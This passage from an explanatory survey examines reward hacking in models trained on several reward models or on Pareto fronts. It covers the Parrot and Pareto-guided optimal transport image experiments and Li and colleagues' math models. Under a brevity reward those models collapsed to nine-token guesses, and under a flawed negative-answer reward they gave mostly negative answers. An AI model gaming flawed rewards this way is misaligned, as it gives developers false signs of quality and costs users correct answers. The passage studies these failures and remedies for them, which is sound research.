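Both tests assume that the system is fixed before testing, that the requirements are independent draws from $\mathcal{T}$, and that the examples are fresh. A developer who uses the results to improve the system needs new requirements for the next test. The guarantees also don't establish that $\mathcal{T}$ represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave that problem open. They suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, but warn that the agent might share blind spots with the system under test.

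Whether the requirements catch Exploit depends heavily on $\mathcal{T}$. If the three reward models serve as requirements with a minimum score of 6, Exploit passes all three. If 5% of the requirements in $\mathcal{T}$ would reliably expose it, there is a 4.6% chance that 60 independent draws include none of them. But if every requirement in $\mathcal{T}$ overrates Exploit as the three models do, it will pass no matter how many the developer draws.

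## What training experiments with several reward models show

A Pareto filter chooses among existing plans. If developers use dominance to train a model, each round of training changes what the model produces in the next, so a small bias towards one kind of plan can grow. Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues trained language models on combined scores from an ensemble, such as the average or the minimum. In a few other experiments, mostly with image generators, researchers trained models on the Pareto front itself.

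### Learning only from undominated images

In *Parrot*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. Four reward models scored each image for its beauty, its match to the prompt, its emotional tone and how much people would like it. For each prompt, the researchers generated a batch of images and trained the model only on those that no other image in the batch dominated.

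About 20% to 30% of the images in batches of 256 were undominated. The formula for independent scores predicts 17%, so the four models' scores conflicted slightly more than independent scores would.

Training on a weighted sum of the four rewards raised the beauty score but lowered the score for emotional tone, while Parrot raised all four. In a study with human raters, Parrot's images also beat those of the other systems on all four qualities.

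Learning only from undominated images doesn't protect against a large error in one model, because training still weights each remaining image in proportion to its score under one of the reward models. In the five-plan example, an update on model 1 would give Tuned-1 a weight of 20 and Sound a weight of 7. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the quality measures limit how well their method works. *POCA* (2026), a later method for generating images that contain text, also selects a Pareto set during training.

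### Moving images towards a front

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested a more elaborate method on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. They used four reward models of very different quality. CLIP and ICT score how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS and HP predict human preferences. In their tests of how well each model predicted which images people preferred, CLIP was right 60.30% of the time, HPS 72.88%, ICT 87.58% and HP 88.47%.

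The method works in four steps:

1. Before training, the original generator makes 50 images for each prompt. The scores of the undominated ones form a separate front for that prompt.
2. During training, the method takes new images that the front dominates and works out the cheapest way to match their scores to points on the front. The cost of a match is the squared distance between the two sets of scores. The generator then learns to reduce the total cost.
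3. Every 100 training steps, a vision-language model (GPT-4o) compares the latest images with examples of the damage that each reward model tends to cause. If it recognises the damage, it removes that reward model and returns training to an earlier checkpoint.
4. Once the remaining reward models seem stable, the method stops using the stored fronts. It moves each new image towards the current images that dominate it, so the target can keep rising.

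Ba and colleagues use separate fronts because the best achievable score varies between prompts. They argue that a single global target pushes scores for some prompts beyond what any good image could reach. But in the loss function they criticise, the weighted scores are subtracted from a constant target, and changing that constant doesn't change the direction of training. More importantly, the pull towards a stored front weakens as images approach it, whereas ordinary maximisation keeps pushing scores higher. In that respect, the stored fronts work like the reward targets Moskovitz and colleagues used.

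The third step was important. At step 200, the vision-language model detected oversaturated colours and distorted detail and removed HPS. At step 600, it detected pixelated textures and removed CLIP. Training finished with only the two most accurate reward models. Simple statistics couldn't have replaced these visual checks. When the damage from HPS began, one measure of change in the score distributions jumped for all four models, so it couldn't identify which one was responsible.

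Ba and colleagues measured success by comparing each new image with one from the original generator. The joint domination rate is the share of new images that dominate the original image under a given set of reward models, and the joint collapse rate is the share that the original image dominates. If the new images were no better and the reward models' scores were unrelated, the joint domination rate would be 25% for two models and 6.25% for four.

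| Training method | Joint domination, ICT and HP | Joint domination, all four | Joint collapse, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| Weighted sum of all four (best collapse rate) | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Stored fronts only | 34.07% | 7.35% | 7.23% |
| Current fronts only | 21.51% | 9.38% | 4.04% |
| Stored fronts, weak models removed | 38.54% | 14.89% | 4.29% |
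| Full method without optimal transport | 18.15% | 10.78% | 6.68% |
| Full method | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

With stored fronts alone, about as many images got worse under all four models as got better, a poorer result than the weighted sum's. Removing the weak reward models raised the four-model domination rate from 7.35% to 14.89%. Training on HP alone, the most accurate model, also did slightly better on that measure than the weighted sum of all four. *Strong Reward Only*, an abstract describing what appears to be an earlier version of the method, similarly concludes that using several rewards doesn't inherently prevent reward hacking and that the benefit depends heavily on how reliable the reward models are.

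These rates come from the reward models, so they can't reveal an error the models share. A generator that switched from Default to Exploit would have a joint domination rate of 100%. The human comparisons are better evidence. Ten people judged images for 300 prompts and preferred the full method to the original generator 76.34% of the time, to the weighted sum 79.57% of the time and to training on HP alone 61.29% of the time. The method's images also had the highest average scores under three reward models not used in training, although by small margins.

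The experiment therefore supports the system as a whole, which includes removing bad reward models. It gives much less support to the idea that a Pareto front can make bad reward models safe to use.

### Correct answers and short answers

Li and colleagues adapted the method to language models that solve math problems. They combined the correctness reward with either the brevity reward described earlier, for responses under 200 tokens, or a reward for a negative final answer. The reward for negative answers simulates a flaw in a grader, since the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems.

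The training algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and trains the model to produce more of those that score above the group's average. In the adapted method, every response on the group's Pareto front scores 0. Any other response scores minus its squared distance from the nearest point on the front, measured after the two rewards are put on a common scale. This version tests the front without the other safeguards, which are stored fronts and a vision-language model that can remove a bad reward.

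The table shows pass@4 for two sizes of the Qwen3 language model. Pass@4 is the share of new problems for which at least one of four answers is right.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Average of the two | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Distance from the front | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
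| Lower of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gated reward | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

Training on the Pareto front was about as bad as training on the average. With the brevity reward, responses shrank to about nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. With the reward for negative answers, almost every final answer was negative. Two Llama models trained with the reward for negative answers had similar results, with pass@4 falling to 0.080 and 0.094, compared with 0.939 and 0.926 for correctness alone.

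The worst-case rule, which takes the lower of the two rewards, didn't help much either. It gives no reward for a long correct answer, so a model that can solve a problem only by writing out the steps isn't rewarded for solving it. When one of the rewards is for negative answers, the rule can reward a response only on the few problems whose correct answer is negative. The smaller model learned less than it would have from correctness alone, and the larger one ended up giving negative answers 76% of the time.

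### Why the front didn't prevent the collapse

The two failures have different causes. When the right answer is positive, no response can earn both rewards. A correct answer earns one and a wrong negative answer earns the other, so both are on the front and training rewards them equally. The wrong negative answer is much easier to produce, so the model drifts towards it. The same weakness keeps Tuned-1 on the front.

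With the brevity reward, a short correct answer dominates both long correct answers and short guesses, so the dominance test gives the right result. But this helps training only if the model produces short correct answers. Before training, 0.6% of the smaller model's responses and 0.3% of the larger model's were short and correct.

Suppose a group of eight responses has two long correct answers, four short wrong ones and two long wrong ones. The long correct answers and the short wrong ones are both on the Pareto front and get equal credit, while the long wrong answers lose credit. The short wrong answers get twice as much reinforcement in total as the long correct ones because there are twice as many of them. On a harder problem, the group may contain no correct answers. The short wrong answers then dominate the long wrong ones because they are equally incorrect but shorter. In both cases,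 the model learns to stop writing out its reasoning, which it needs to find correct answers that it could later shorten.

In one training run with rewards for correctness and length, *GPDPO* found that 87.96% of the 52,631 dominance comparisons it examined involved a tie on one reward. These comparisons supply most of the training signal in that setting, but some can favour a wrong answer merely because it is short.

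A model learns nothing from a group of answers in which none dominates another. For example, if a group contains only long correct answers and short wrong ones, all of them are on the Pareto front. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), which trains language models to write code, includes a variant in which the model also learns nothing from such groups.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the collapse is hard to reverse. They adapted Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained method to require at least half of the responses to be short. Once the models met that requirement, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps, after which training rewarded only correctness. The models still ended up with nine-token answers and pass@4 of 0.140 and 0.222. When a model no longer writes full solutions, training has very few of them to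 reward.

Choosing among the finished models by their average scores wouldn't have solved the problem. On the smaller Qwen model, training on the front produced responses that were correct 13.7% of the time and almost always short, while training on correctness alone produced responses that were correct 31.0% of the time and short 11.4% of the time. Neither model dominates the other, so a Pareto filter would keep both.

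### A model of how the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a simple model in which a system repeatedly chooses among three kinds of response. An *easy* response always earns the second reward, such as the one for brevity, and is also correct with probability $\eta$. A *careful* response earns both rewards with the same probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it earns only the correctness reward with probability $\rho$ and nothing with probability $1-\rho$. The third kind of response never earns a reward.

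Write $f(c, a)$ for the combined reward, where $c$ is 1 if the response is correct and $a$ is 1 if it earns the second reward. Suppose the rule treats the two rewards symmetrically, so that $f(1,0) = f(0,1)$. The average combined reward of an easy response then exceeds that of a careful one by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,[\,f(1,0) - f(0,0)\,].$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and earning one reward is worth more than earning none. If earning both is also worth at least as much as earning one, Li and colleagues prove that the expected updates of their training algorithm lead to a system that always gives easy responses, even if it starts out giving mostly careful ones.

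With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $f$ as the average of the two rewards, an easy response earns 0.55 on average and a careful one earns 0.505. The system starts with 45% careful responses, 5% easy ones and 50% that earn nothing. After about 10,000 updates, it gives easy responses 99% of the time, even though they are correct only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for careful ones. The small advantage in combined reward is enough to cause this loss of accuracy because each update makes the easy response more common and so easier to reinforce again.

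Whether the outcome is a mistake depends on what people want. If the true objective is a weighted sum of the two rewards, with weight $w_P$ on correctness and $w_A$ on brevity, the careful response is better exactly when $\rho w_P > w_A$. Someone who values brevity almost as much as correctness might prefer the guesses.

The theorem covers rules that score each response from its own two rewards. It doesn't strictly cover training on the front, where a response's score also depends on the rest of the group, although the experiments ended the same way. It also doesn't cover the worst-case rule, because that rule gives no credit for earning only one reward. In this model, the worst-case rule gives both kinds of response an average score of $\eta$, so it doesn't favor careful ones.

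### Giving one reward priority

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for the second reward only when the response is correct:

$$f(c, a) = c\,\frac{1 + \lambda a}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. The rule never ranks a dominated response above one that dominates it. Unlike dominance, it also ranks a long correct answer above a short wrong one. In the simple model, training with this rule leads to careful responses from any starting point if $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$.

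In the experiments with the brevity reward, the gated rule shortened responses by 33% on the smaller Qwen model and 44% on the larger one, compared with training on correctness alone. Pass@4 fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The gated models also gave short, correct answers more often than the models trained on the front (16.4% against 13.7% for the smaller model and 33.2% against 19.4% for the larger). Accuracy fell more on the Llama models, where single answers were correct about 66% and 63% of the time, compared with 77% after training on correctness alone.

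Giving correctness a larger weight was less reliable. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the other reward, the larger Qwen model still reached a pass@4 of 0.616 under the reward for negative answers, but the smaller one fell to 0.040. Both collapsed under the brevity reward. The training algorithm divides each group's scores by their spread, so when no answer in a group is correct, even a tiny reward for brevity has its full effect.

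A developer using the gated rule must decide which reward gets priority. Li and colleagues propose training the model briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes its outputs least, reasoning that shortcuts usually look unlike anything the original model would write. This test chose the correctness reward in every setting. On the Qwen mathematics tasks, training on the second reward changed the model's outputs 2.8 to 23 times as much as training on correctness did.

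But a small change doesn't prove that a reward is right, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model might change the language model very little if it favours a mistake the language model already makes often. The method also assumes that at least one reward has no unusual shortcut, and that a single reward deserves priority. Those assumptions are reasonable here because one reward checks answers against a known solution, but they are much harder to justify for several learned reward models that are all guesses at the same objective.

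The gated formula can go wrong in the five-plan example. The developer could apply it to the numerical scores with $\lambda = 1$ for each of the other two models. Giving priority to model 2 or model 3 would then select Sound, but giving priority to model 1 would select Tuned-1, by 40 to 35. If Exploit were available, it would win with a score of 57 whichever model had priority.
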